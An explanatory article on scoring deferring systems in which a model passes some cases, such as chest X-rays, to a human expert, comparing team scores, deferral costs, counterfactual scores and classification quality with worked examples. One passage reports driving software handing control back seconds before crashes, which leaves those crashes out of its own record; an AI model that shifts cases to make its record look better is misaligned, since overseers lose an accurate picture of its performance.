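# Scoring a model and a human expert together when the model defers cases to the expert

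## How a deferring system works and what there is to measure

A deferring system divides decisions between a machine-learning model and a human expert. The model answers some cases by itself, and the rest go to the expert, whose answer becomes the system's answer. This suits work such as medical imaging or fraud detection, where cases arrive faster than people can read them or mistakes are too serious to leave everything to software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud teams in which a model processes most of the day's purchases and human analysts handle only the most difficult, perhaps 5% of them.

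Such a system is harder to score than a model or a person alone because there are two parties to score, each answers only some of the cases, and the expert usually gets the hard ones.

### The model, the rejector and the expert

In one example from *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023), a hospital buys a chest X-ray reader from an outside company. For each film, the software either returns a diagnosis or declines to, and a radiologist reads every film it declines. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) writes such a system as a triple (f, g, h), where f is the model, h is the expert, and g is a rule that takes a case x and returns 0 or 1. The system's answer is f(x) if g(x) = 0 and h(x) if g(x) = 1.

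The system usually computes a reject score for each case, which is high when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, and defers the case if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold determines how many cases go to the expert. A hospital that wants the software to read 60% of its films can compute reject scores for a batch of past films and set the threshold so that 60% of them fall below it. Some systems instead defer with a certain probability, so the model may read one film and defer a similar one. This randomness affects how well an outsider can estimate the answers the model withheld.

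The rule can also sit in different places. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call it the rejector in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that may decline to answer, and distinguish the designs by how data flows through them. A separated rejector screens cases before they reach the model, typically to catch a film unlike anything in the training data. A dependent rejector uses the model's output to judge how likely a mistake is. An integrated rejector is part of the model, which has one extra output that means "no answer".

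The rejector's design affects whether an evaluator can find the model's hidden prediction, which is the answer the model would have given on a rejected case. With a dependent rejector, the model has already computed this prediction, though the system may not have kept it. A separated rejector turns cases away before the model runs, so the evaluator would have to run the model on the rejected case to get its prediction.

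### Rejection at a fixed cost, and deferral to someone who can be wrong

Models that decline to answer are much older than systems that take account of the expert who answers instead. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems and showed how the error rate trades off against the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates Chow's model by assigning a loss to wrong answers and a fixed loss to rejections, then minimizing the expected total. The best policy is to reject a case when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss for rejecting.

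Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs c. If the more likely diagnosis has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the model should answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the example value in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model answers when p is above 0.8. Rejection is useful only if c is below one half, because guessing the more likely of two diagnoses is wrong at most half the time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) includes this restriction in its description of the fixed-cost setting.

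This calculation does not depend on what happens to a film after it is rejected. The reject cost is 0.2 whether the film goes to the best radiologist in the building or to one at the end of a night shift. The calculation also leaves out the hidden prediction. Franc and colleagues also treat versions of the problem that replace the reject cost with a target for the error rate or for the share of cases answered. They point out that the predictions on rejected cases can be arbitrary in those versions, since they never enter the sum.

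Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, changed the problem by putting the next decision-maker into the formula. In their terms, rejection learning minimises the first of these totals and learning to defer minimises the second:

- rejection: the sum over all cases of (1 − R) × (model's loss) + R × c
- deferral: the sum over all cases of (1 − R) × (model's loss) + R × (expert's loss)

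Here R is 1 for a case the model passes on and 0 for a case it answers. The two formulas differ only in that a constant has become a quantity that varies from case to case, but they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the model is right on 70% of films of a difficult kind. At a reject cost of 0.2, Chow's rule rejects them because the model's error rate of 0.3 is higher. But if the radiologist is right on only 60% of the same films, passing them on raises the system's error rate on them from 30% to 40%. Madras and colleagues give melanoma as an example. A model may be poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

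They also prove that rejection is a special case of deferral, in which the expert has the same loss α on every case and each deferral carries a fee γ for the expert's time. Every deferral then has the same total loss, α + γ, so the problem becomes Chow's with c = α + γ. The simplest example is an expert who is always right, with α = 0. For other experts, how well rejection approximates deferral depends on how much the expert's loss varies from case to case.

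*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had annotated. The software alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%, with the software ahead on some conditions and behind on others. Different combinations of radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues had to pool them into one composite reader, and the 91.9% figure hides any differences between individuals. It is still better evidence about experts than most of the field has had, because, as they note, the standard practice in this research is to simulate the human readings.

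### What the records hold

Let S be the model's score on a case, 1 if its prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. S has a value even if nobody saw the prediction. Let E be the expert's score on the same scale, and let R be defined as before. Finer scales are possible, such as those that reward well-judged probabilities, but scoring right or wrong is enough for most purposes. The coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and the rejection rate is one minus the coverage.

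Each film then has two possible results, S if the model's answer stands and E if the radiologist's does. The system's score on the film is (1 − R) × S + R × E, which equals S when R is 0 and E when R is 1. Whether the other result is available depends on what was recorded.

| | Model's score S | Expert's score E |
|---|---|---|
| Answered case (R = 0) | known | missing |
| Rejected case (R = 1) | known only if someone stored the hidden prediction or can rerun the model | known |

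Both columns depend on eventually learning the true diagnosis, which isn't always possible. Leitão and colleagues give the example of a declined purchase, which nobody can later prove was fraudulent.

The gap at the top right is normal in a working system. Deferring is meant to spare the expert most of the cases, so nobody knows how the expert would have done on them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model backed by human experts with limited capacity, where the system must learn its deferral rule from human feedback on the cases it chose to defer. Leitão and colleagues add that deferred cases are different in kind from the rest, so an evaluator cannot fill the gap by assuming that the expert performs equally well on all cases. Research data sets can include expert answers that a hospital's daily log lacks. In the X-ray collection that Sun and colleagues used, software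 and radiologists had both read the same images, so an evaluator can compare them on any subset.

The gap at the bottom left is different because it depends on who is evaluating the system. Palomba and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can obtain the model's prediction on every case, such as a development team testing its own system, from those who have predictions only for the cases the model answered. Running the model on the other cases may be expensive or have side effects, or its owner may be reluctant to show an outside auditor the withheld predictions. The hospital that bought its X-ray reader may well be in this second situation, since the vendor could charge extra for the withheld diagnoses.

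Recent systems are easier to measure when they record the model's own answer on deferred cases. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a chest X-ray system that attaches a suggested label to each film it defers, so its answer on those films is known. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a forecasting system that can buy an expert's forecast for a fee. The system always makes its own forecast and learns the true outcome, so it can compute its own loss even when it used the expert's forecast. It generally can't compute the loss of an expert it did not consult.

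If the model's answer on a rejected case was recorded, the expert and the model can be compared by subtraction, E − S. Otherwise the comparison is counterfactual, because it sets the radiologist's actual reading against the diagnosis the software would have given if the system had let it answer. Medical studies face the same problem, since a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, and one of the two results is always missing. Palomba and colleagues borrow the framework that statisticians built for that problem. With a deferring system, however, anyone with access to the model can recover the missing result by running the model on the film after the radiologist has read it. Anyone without access must estimate S on the rejected cases, which is possible only under certain conditions.

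### One hundred X-rays

Choe and colleagues constructed a small example that adapts easily to the hospital. There are 100 films, 50 easy and 50 hard. Model A answers all the easy films correctly. It would be right on 80% of the hard films, but it rejects 80% of them at random. It therefore answers ten hard films, eight of them correctly, and rejects 40, of which it would have got 32 right.

Model B works the same way but gets only 60% of the hard films right. It answers ten of them, six correctly, and would have been right on 24 of the 40 it rejects.

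Their example has no expert. We can add a radiologist who reads the 40 rejected films and gets 36 right. If both models reject the same 40 films, the radiologist's results are the same with either model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy films answered | 50, all right | 50, all right |
| Hard films answered | 10, of which 8 right | 10, of which 6 right |
| All films answered | 60, of which 58 right | 60, of which 56 right |
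| Hard films rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected films the model would have got right | 32 | 24 |
| Rejected films the radiologist got right | 36 | 36 |

Someone who sees only the hospital's log has every row of this table except the one containing 32 and 24, provided the log also marks which films were hard. Without that mark, the log is easy to misread. The radiologist made four mistakes in 40 films, a higher error rate than Model A's two in 60, but the radiologist saw only hard films. Model A made both of its mistakes on the ten hard films it answered.

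The totals also don't show which films each party got wrong. A would have misread eight of the rejected films, and the radiologist misread four. If the radiologist's four errors were all among A's eight, the radiologist corrected four of A's mistakes and introduced none. If none were, the radiologist corrected all eight but misread four films that A would have read correctly. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of both answers for each film.

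An evaluator therefore has to decide what to calculate from such a table before deciding how to fill it in. The quantity an evaluation sets out to estimate is called its estimand. One estimand is the share of the 40 rejected films that A would have read correctly. A developer can run the model on those films and count 32 correct readings. An outsider might infer the share from the ten hard films that A did answer, since only chance separated those ten from the other 40. Both methods have the same estimand, but the rival scores for deferring systems have different ones. Some concern the answers the system finally gave, others the answers the model withheld, and others the difference between the expert's and the model's performance on the deferred films.

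## The case for scoring the team's final answers

When a diagnostic system defers some scans to a radiologist, each patient still receives one diagnosis, and it matters little to the patient whether the software or the radiologist made it. Most research on learning to defer therefore scores the system's final answers. Madras and colleagues argued that anyone building a model for a larger pipeline should train and evaluate the whole pipeline rather than the model alone.

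One reason is that the separate scores of the model and the expert can be a poor guide to the team's score. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give an example from detecting hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They compared how often harmless tweets were flagged when written in African-American English and when not. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. A system that deferred to whichever of the two was more confident had a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's. With a different simulated expert, whose own gap was larger at 0.084, the same kind of system had a smaller gap of 0.151.

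### The team score and the cost of deferring

The team score is the average of the system's score, (1 − R) × S + R × E, over all cases. In the example of 100 films, adding the model's correct answers to the radiologist's gives a team score of (58 + 36) / 100 = 0.94 with Model A and (56 + 36) / 100 = 0.92 with Model B. The hospital can calculate the team score from its own log once it knows the true diagnoses. It doesn't need the diagnoses that the vendor withheld.

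Research papers usually express the team score as a loss. Mozannar and Sontag count an error whenever the party that answers is wrong, so their loss is one minus the team score.

The plain team score treats the expert's time as free. To correct this, an evaluator can charge a cost c for every deferral, which gives

team score − c × rejection rate.

The penalty for deferring is in the same units as the score, so at c = 0.05, twenty deferrals lower the score as much as one wrong diagnosis. A's team then scores 0.94 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.92, and B's scores 0.90. Both models defer 40 films, so the penalty doesn't change their order, but it can reverse the order of two systems that defer different amounts. Mozannar and Sontag also allow the penalty to vary from case to case, for example if some films take much longer to read.

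Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a false alarm in medicine usually does less harm than a missed disease. An evaluator can allow for this without changing the formula by scoring each answer according to the harm it does, instead of as 1 or 0.

### The best rule, case by case

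Once the score is fixed, the best deferral rule follows from a line of algebra. With the cost included, the score on one case is (1 − R) × S + R × (E − c), which rearranges to

S + R × (E − S − c).

The first term is the same whether or not the system defers, so deferring helps exactly when E − S − c is positive. Nobody knows E or S when the film arrives, so the rule is to defer when the expert's expected score given the film, minus c, exceeds the model's. The cases don't affect each other, so making the best choice on each film also gives the best average.

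Mozannar and Sontag proved this for right-or-wrong scoring without a cost, where the rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the version with a cost in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, for models that are already trained. They call it Chow's rule, although Chow's original rule did not take the expert into account.

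On the hard films in the example, Model A has an expected score of 0.8. The radiologist got 36 of 40 right, so we assume an expected score of 0.9 for the radiologist on hard films. If the penalty for a deferral is less than the difference of 0.1, the best rule sends all 50 hard films to the radiologist, including the ten that A answered. If the penalty is larger, A should read every film. For Model B, the threshold is 0.3. Neither model should defer an easy film if deferring carries any penalty, because both read all the easy films correctly.

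Hospitals may find it hard to put a price on a radiologist's time but easy to say how many films the radiologist can read. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) replaced the cost of deferral with a cap on the share of cases deferred. They proved that the best rule still defers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The cap determines this threshold, which equals the reduction in expected loss from the last place in the radiologist's queue. If the cap is loose, the threshold falls to zero, so the rule never defers a film that the model would read better just because the radiologist has spare capacity. With a cap of 40 films, Model A's system is already doing as well as it can, because it cannot tell hard films apart and fills all 40 of the radiologist's places with them.

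With a cap, the decision on one film depends on what else has arrived. Alves and colleagues add that the cap has to hold each day, because a light load on other days doesn't help an analyst who has too many cases today. Their system estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods.

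The team score also affects how a developer should train the model. Okati and colleagues showed that the best model for answering every case is generally not the best one for a team, because part of its training went into cases the human will handle. A developer who cares only about the team score should let the model get worse on those cases if that makes it better on the cases it answers itself.

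### Choosing one answer or combining two

Even the best rule can only choose between two finished answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which any such choice wastes most of what the two parties know. There are four possible diagnoses, and two yes-or-no facts about the patient together determine which is correct. The model sees only the first, which might summarise the vital signs, and the doctor sees only the second, which might come from talking to the patient. Each can rule out two of the four diagnoses and has to guess between the others, so each is right half the time.

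A deferral rule that uses only the first fact can't improve on this. The doctor and the model are each right half the time, so the team score is 1/2 however many patients the rule passes to the doctor. If the doctor instead told the model the second fact, the model could name the correct diagnosis every time, and the score would be 1.

The figure of 1/2 depends on both parties guessing at random. If the doctor instead always guessed that the first fact was "no", a rule could defer exactly the patients for whom it was "no", and the doctor would be right on all of them. The model would still be right on half of the others, so the team would score 3/4, well short of what the two facts together allow.

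Results on real data were more modest. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians, and simulated an expert by drawing at random from the physicians' findings. When the expert said only whether the patient was healthy, a model that took this verdict as an extra input did about as well as ordinary deferral, and all the methods barely beat the expert alone. When the model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5% over deferral. Some of that gain probably came from pooling several physicians' opinions, since the ordinary deferral system received only one simulated opinion.

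An expert's answer can also be useful when it is wrong in a predictable way. In their forecasting study, Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Buying the forecast may not be worthwhile for a system that must use it unchanged, but it would be for one that can subtract the error. Their own system learns such corrections. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total of prediction error and fees than seven systems that used the answers unchanged.

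Scoring final answers is still sound, because the team score can compare a system that combines the model's and expert's answers with one that defers, if E on a referred case becomes the score of the combined answer. However, a system can follow the best deferral rule exactly and still make poor use of its expert.

But combining answers also has problems. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied whether the stated probabilities remain accurate when a human and a model work together. They proved that two existing ways of merging the answers generally lose some of the accuracy of the human's own judgement, partly because the human supplies only a label, not the probabilities behind it. Deferral leaves the human's answer intact, but it needs a rule to identify the cases where the human is better. The researchers argue that no rule can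 fully identify these cases when the human relies on information the system cannot observe, as the doctor does in the four-diagnosis example.

### Coverage curves and the two baselines

A single team score describes a system at one threshold. Researchers usually vary the threshold and plot the team score against coverage, the share of cases the model answers. At a coverage of 1 the model answers everything, and at 0 the expert does, so the ends of the curve are the scores of the model alone and the expert alone. Pugnana and colleagues set the threshold for each coverage level on one batch of data, measured accuracy on another, and drew the model-alone and expert-alone scores as horizontal lines across the plot. A good system's curve rises above both lines at some intermediate coverage.

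*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports a curve of this shape, where the system is more accurate than both the model and the best expert over a range of settings. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) reports that its system outperforms both at every coverage strictly between 0 and 1, in a benchmark where the simulated humans' accuracy varies with their workload.

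Deferring cases at random gives a third comparison, a straight line between the results of deferring no cases and deferring all of them. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) uses this line as a reference and summarizes each curve by the area under it. The area is convenient for ranking methods, but it gives weight to coverage levels that a particular hospital would never choose.

The 100 films show what the baselines add. The log doesn't contain the radiologist's score on films the model answered, so the figures below use an assumed radiologist accuracy of 90% on hard films and 100% on easy ones.

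| Who reads what | Score with Model A | Score with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads everything | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Radiologist reads 40 films picked at random | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Radiologist reads 40 hard films, as in the example | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Radiologist reads all 50 hard films | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Radiologist reads everything | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A's team scores four points higher than A alone but one point lower than the radiologist alone. If the radiologist's time costs c per film, the team incurs that cost on only 40% of films, so it comes out ahead of the radiologist once c exceeds about 0.017. The table also shows that A's and B's teams score the same when the radiologist reads all the hard films, even though B is much worse than A at reading them, because the team score then includes neither model's answers on the films where they differ.

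Published results can look different when compared with the expert's accuracy alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten categories with labels from many crowdworkers, and simulated an average annotator who was right 95.22% of the time. Their system scored 96.29%. An older method, which compares separate estimates of the model's and the expert's confidence, scored 95.09%, slightly less than the annotator alone. The older method classified 79% of the images without the annotator, so it may still have been the better system for someone short of annotators.

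### A system that defers everything

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of the team score, though their purpose was to compare training methods. They froze an image classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and trained only a final layer to choose between naming a category and deferring to one of several annotators. For each run, they randomly drew 5, 10 or 20 real annotators from CIFAR-10H who had each labelled at least 200 images, and they repeated each setting with five different draws. They used 6,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test.

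One of the six deferral methods, which Mao and colleagues published in 2025, deferred every image. The table compares it with Montreuil and colleagues' own method and with the classifier alone. Each cell gives the results for 5, 10 and 20 annotators, in that order.

| | Team accuracy | Classifier's own accuracy on all images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method that deferred everything | 0.950, 0.948, 0.948 | 0.116, 0.077, 0.045 | 0, 0, 0 |
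| Montreuil and colleagues' method | 0.960, 0.958, 0.961 | 0.892, 0.892, 0.889 | 0.517, 0.517, 0.530 |
| Classifier alone | 0.889, 0.889, 0.888 | 0.889, 0.889, 0.888 | 1, 1, 1 |

Random guessing among ten categories is right about 10% of the time, so the first system had no working classifier. Its team accuracy was still about six points above that of a competent classifier alone, and only about one point below that of the best system in the study. Montreuil and colleagues trace the failure to the method's training loss, which gives equal credit for naming the right category and for deferring to any annotator who is right. The loss also corrects the model only weakly when it gives both options a low probability. The method came with a proof that minimising its loss leads in principle to the best decisions, but this evidently did not guarantee that training would reach them.

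The annotators' figures are partly artificial, because the researchers filled in a prediction based on how common each category was whenever a chosen annotator had not labelled an image. This makes 0.95 a less reliable measure of human accuracy, but it has little bearing on the collapse, which also occurred in their two other experiments. On ordinary CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who were right about 70% of the time, the same method again deferred everything and scored 0.703, against about 0.91 for the classifier alone. On a task of identifying forest types, where the experts were other models, it scored 0.877, against 0.929 for the classifier alone. The failure was visible in the team score only when the experts were worse than the classifier.

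Defenders of the team score can reasonably reply that if the expert is better on every case and costs nothing, deferring everything is the right decision and should score well. Alves and colleagues similarly note that, without a limit on workload, the best assignment for a team with one outstanding member sends that person every case, which no real team could do. The fault would then lie in leaving out the cost of deferral. With five annotators and a cost of 0.1 per deferral, the system that defers everything drops from 0.950 to 0.850. The classifier alone stays at 0.889, and Montreuil and colleagues' system, which defers about half the images, scores about 0.912. A cap on deferrals would rule out the system that defers everything.

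This reply works only if people include the cost of deferring to the expert. Pugnana and colleagues note that most papers set it to zero. In their X-ray experiments, adding a cost of 0.2 during training raised the accuracy of ordinary deferral by roughly 3% at coverages of 80% and 90%, because the model learned to rely less on the expert.

The right baseline also helps. Comparing the team with the model alone would have made the collapsed system look like a success, while comparing it with the expert alone shows no gain, because the team and the expert are the same. Reporting coverage beside the team score, as Mozannar and Sontag did and as *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) does, makes the problem obvious.

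A hospital might still want to know how the system performs when the radiologist is away. Alves and colleagues warn that a model trained jointly with its deferral rule tends to be worst on the cases it expects to defer, so the system is fragile if experts become unavailable. Neither a deferral cost nor the expert-alone baseline measures how well the model would do on those cases. The third figure that Mozannar and Sontag report, the classifier's accuracy on the cases it answered, doesn't measure this either, because a system with zero coverage answers no cases. Montreuil and colleagues could see that the classifier had failed only because they scored its predictions on images it had deferred.

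## The case for scoring the model's unseen answers or its choice of rejections

A hospital may want to know how good its X-ray software is, apart from the radiologist. The log gives the share of answered films that the software read correctly, which was 97% for Model A (58 of 60) and 93% for Model B (56 of 60). This figure is misleading as a grade for the model, because anyone can raise it by making the model answer fewer films. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) defend it for one purpose, which is to tell a patient whose film the software answered how likely that answer is to be wrong.

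### Accuracy on the answered cases

In *WisdomNet* (2026), a network with a reject option made no errors on any of the standard test sets, where ordinary networks were wrong on about 1% to 3.7% of cases. It rejected every case that was hard for it, including some it had classified correctly. The 0% error rate doesn't show how many correct answers the network rejected to reach it. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) makes the general point that a system that rejects all its mistakes is 100% accurate on the cases it answers, even if it also rejects many correct answers.

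The score on answered cases can also change when the model stays the same. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, gave five language models a set of factual questions under instructions that made them more or less willing to refuse. Under the most cautious instruction, every model was more accurate on the questions it attempted than under the least cautious one, but answered fewer questions correctly overall. Choe and colleagues compared two confidence thresholds on a single image classifier. The stricter threshold raised the average score on answered images by 0.06 and cut coverage by 20 percentage points.

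Reporting coverage beside accuracy helps, but the two numbers may favor different models. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, a straight line divided points in a square into two classes, and 15% of the labels were random noise. One classifier used the correct line and the other used a curved one, and each rejected points near its own boundary. The first was right on 86% of the points it answered and covered 55% of them. The second was right on 81% and covered 62%, so one could argue for either. If both had answered everything, the first would have been right on 86% of points and the second on 74%. The second classifier had rejected many of its mistakes, since its figures imply that it would have been right on only about 63% of the points it rejected.

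### The score without the option to reject

Choe and colleagues therefore propose scoring the model on every case, whether or not it answered. Their counterfactual score is ψ = E[S], where E[ ] is the average over all cases, not the expert's score E. Among the X-ray models, Model A would score 0.90 and Model B 0.80 if each read every X-ray.

Choe and colleagues argue that a model's withheld answers matter because somebody may end up using them. When a partly self-driving car can't identify what is around it with confidence, it can alert the driver to take over, but if the driver is asleep, the car has to act on its own low-confidence prediction. When software defers a film to a radiologist, the radiologist may be just as uncertain or may have a known weakness with films of that kind, and the hospital may then fall back on the software's reading. In a simpler example, a customer tries the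 free versions of two image-recognition services, which decline some images. The paid versions answer every image, and the customer wants to know which of them is better.

Their remaining example is an auditor examining software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and sends uncertain cases to judges. The auditor wants to know how accurate the software would have been for each demographic group if it had answered every case. A model can be equally accurate on the cases it answers from two groups just because it defers most cases from the group it handles badly. Bias in the unused answers harms nobody while judges decide those cases, but it can do harm if someone lowers the confidence threshold for answering to save the judges' time.

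Handing over control can also make a system's safety record look better than it is. According to Choe and colleagues, a 2022 investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the US road safety regulator found 16 incidents in which the software returned control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A score based only on the software's own driving would leave out those crashes.

For the sleeping driver, though, accuracy on the rejected cases alone is a better measure than ψ, because the car needs its fallback only when it has tried to hand over. For the two X-ray models this accuracy is 80% and 60%, a wider gap than the one in ψ. Choe and colleagues accept that users and evaluators need this figure too. The counterfactual score fits better when the expert is missing and the software has to read everything. Suppose the radiologist is away one day in ten and the mix of films is the same on those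 days. With Model A, the hospital scores 0.94 on ordinary days and 0.90 on the others, for an average of 0.936. With Model B, it scores 0.92 and 0.80, for an average of 0.908. The gap between the two teams is now nearly three points, up from two when the radiologist was always there.

Since ψ ignores the rejections, a buyer can use it to compare two products that reject at very different rates, but not to detect a terrible rejector. If Model A sent the radiologist 40 easy films and read all 50 hard ones itself, it would make ten mistakes on the films it answered instead of the current two, but its ψ would still be 0.90. A model also gets a lower ψ if its developers let it get worse on the cases meant for the expert, even though Okati and colleagues showed that doing so can be the best way to build a team.

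Pan and colleagues got the hidden predictions by instructing each language model to answer the questions it had refused. The answer may depend on how the instruction is worded, so a language model's hidden prediction is a little less definite than an X-ray classifier's. An outsider who can't rerun the model can estimate ψ only if the model sometimes answers the kinds of cases it usually rejects.

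### Credit for rejecting mistakes

Condessa and colleagues (*Pattern Recognition*, 2017) wanted to score the model's decision to answer or reject. They sorted the cases into four groups by whether the model answered and whether its prediction was right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, and right | 58 | 56 |
| Answered, and wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Rejected, but would have been right | 32 | 24 |
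| Rejected, and would have been wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Classification quality | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The system made a good decision in the top group, where it gave a right answer, and in the bottom group, where it held back a wrong one. Classification quality is the share of cases in those two groups. It is (58 + 8) / 100 = 0.66 for Model A and (56 + 16) / 100 = 0.72 for Model B. Model B therefore scores higher on classification quality, although Model A scores ten points higher on ψ.

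Condessa and colleagues write the score as a function of the rejection rate r. Let A(r) be the accuracy on answered cases at that rate (the letter has no connection with Model A). The right answers make up A(r)(1 − r) of all cases. To get the rejected mistakes, take all the mistakes the model would make, 1 − A(0), and subtract the ones it actually gave as answers, (1 − A(r))(1 − r). That leaves A(r)(1 − r) + r − A(0). Adding the two groups gives

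Q(r) = 2A(r)(1 − r) + r − A(0).

Choe and colleagues call the same quantity θ. For Model A, θ is 2 × 0.58 + 0.4 − 0.90 = 0.66. The subtracted term, A(0), is ψ, the model's accuracy when it rejects nothing.

Another way to understand the score is to treat the rejector as an error detector that marks each of the model's predictions as good or bad. Classification quality is the accuracy of those marks. Model A's rejector flags eight of the model's ten mistakes, but it also flags 32 of the 90 correct readings. The accuracy on answered cases is the detector's precision, meaning the share of predictions marked good that are correct.

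Because Q(0) is the model's plain accuracy, a developer can plot Q against the rejection rate to see whether rejecting helps and where to stop. *Robust Hyperspectral Image Classification with Rejection Fields* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) did this for an aerial image of Indiana farmland, in which a model assigned each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. Without rejection, the model was right on 73.5% of pixels. Q peaked at 79.2%, when the system rejected the 14.7% of pixels with the least confident predictions. Rejecting lowers Q for both X-ray models, from 0.90 to 0.66 for Model A and from 0.80 to 0.72 for Model B, because each would have read most of its rejected films correctly.

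Language-model researchers now use the same score, which they call "abstain accuracy". Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, used it to compare ways of getting a model to refuse questions it would get wrong. Some of their methods choose the confidence threshold that minimises needless refusals plus wrong answers, which is the same as maximising Q. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives the formula for models that read text in images. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, used it as their main measure across four language models and nine question sets, and reported accuracy on answered questions as a supplement.

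### An implied cost of half an error

Condessa and colleagues offer these measures for cases where the cost of a rejection is unknown. They say that total cost is the ideal measure when that cost is known. But classification quality has a cost built into it. Rejecting a case raises the score by one case if the model had it wrong and lowers it by one case if the model had it right. Rejecting therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely wrong than right, which is Chow's rule with c set to one half.

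Condessa and colleagues prove a more general version for a single model with two rejectors. Suppose one rejects a larger share r₁ and the other a smaller share r₀, and each rejection costs c, where a wrong answer costs 1. The one that rejects more is better overall exactly when

Q(r₁) > Q(r₀) + (2c − 1)(r₁ − r₀).

At c = ½, the last term is zero, so the system with the higher classification quality (Q) is better. At c = 0.2, a system that rejects 30% of cases can be a better choice than one that rejects 10%, even if its Q is up to 12 points lower.

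Classification quality counts each rejection as half an error, which is a large penalty for requesting a second look at an X-ray. With only two possible diagnoses, the best guess is at least 50% likely to be right, so a model with accurate probabilities would maximise its score by answering everything. The score makes more sense with 16 types of land cover, where the best guess can easily be more likely wrong than right.

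### Why the two scores disagree about A and B

Classification quality ranks systems the same way as a rejection cost of one half only if the systems share a model. At that cost, Model A's total loss is 2 for wrong answers plus 20 for rejections, or 0.22 per film, and Model B's is 4 plus 20, or 0.24. Model A therefore does better at that cost, but classification quality still ranks Model B higher.

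A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. If L is the loss per case at a cost of one half, then

Q = 2(1 − L) − ψ.

ψ cancels out in a comparison of two rejectors attached to the same model, but not in a comparison of two models, where the more accurate model has more subtracted. In the X-ray example, both models reject the same 40 films, so B's rejector is no better than A's. B loses two points of classification quality because it gets two fewer answered films right, but gains eight because it would have got eight fewer of the rejected films right. If B had been wrong on all 40, its classification quality would have risen to 0.96 while its ψ fell to 0.56. A vendor paid according to classification quality could therefore earn more by making the model's unseen answers worse.

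This also happens with real data. In the farmland image, the model got all 20 pixels of oats wrong and rejected all 20, so its classification quality for oats was 100%. For hay, it was right on more than 99% of pixels before rejecting any, and its classification quality was 97.7%. The higher score for oats doesn't mean the model is better at recognising oats than hay, though the score is defensible because a model that can't recognise oats should reject them.

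Feng and colleagues' results contain a larger reversal. In one of their methods, a model answers the same question several times and abstains if its answers disagree too much. On a question set called Knowledge Crosswords, ChatGPT was right on 64% of the questions it answered using this method, and the much smaller Mistral-7B on 21%. Yet Mistral-7B's abstain accuracy was higher, at 0.79 against 0.62, because it could answer so few questions correctly that abstaining was nearly always the right decision. This doesn't undermine their conclusions, because they were comparing methods within each model.

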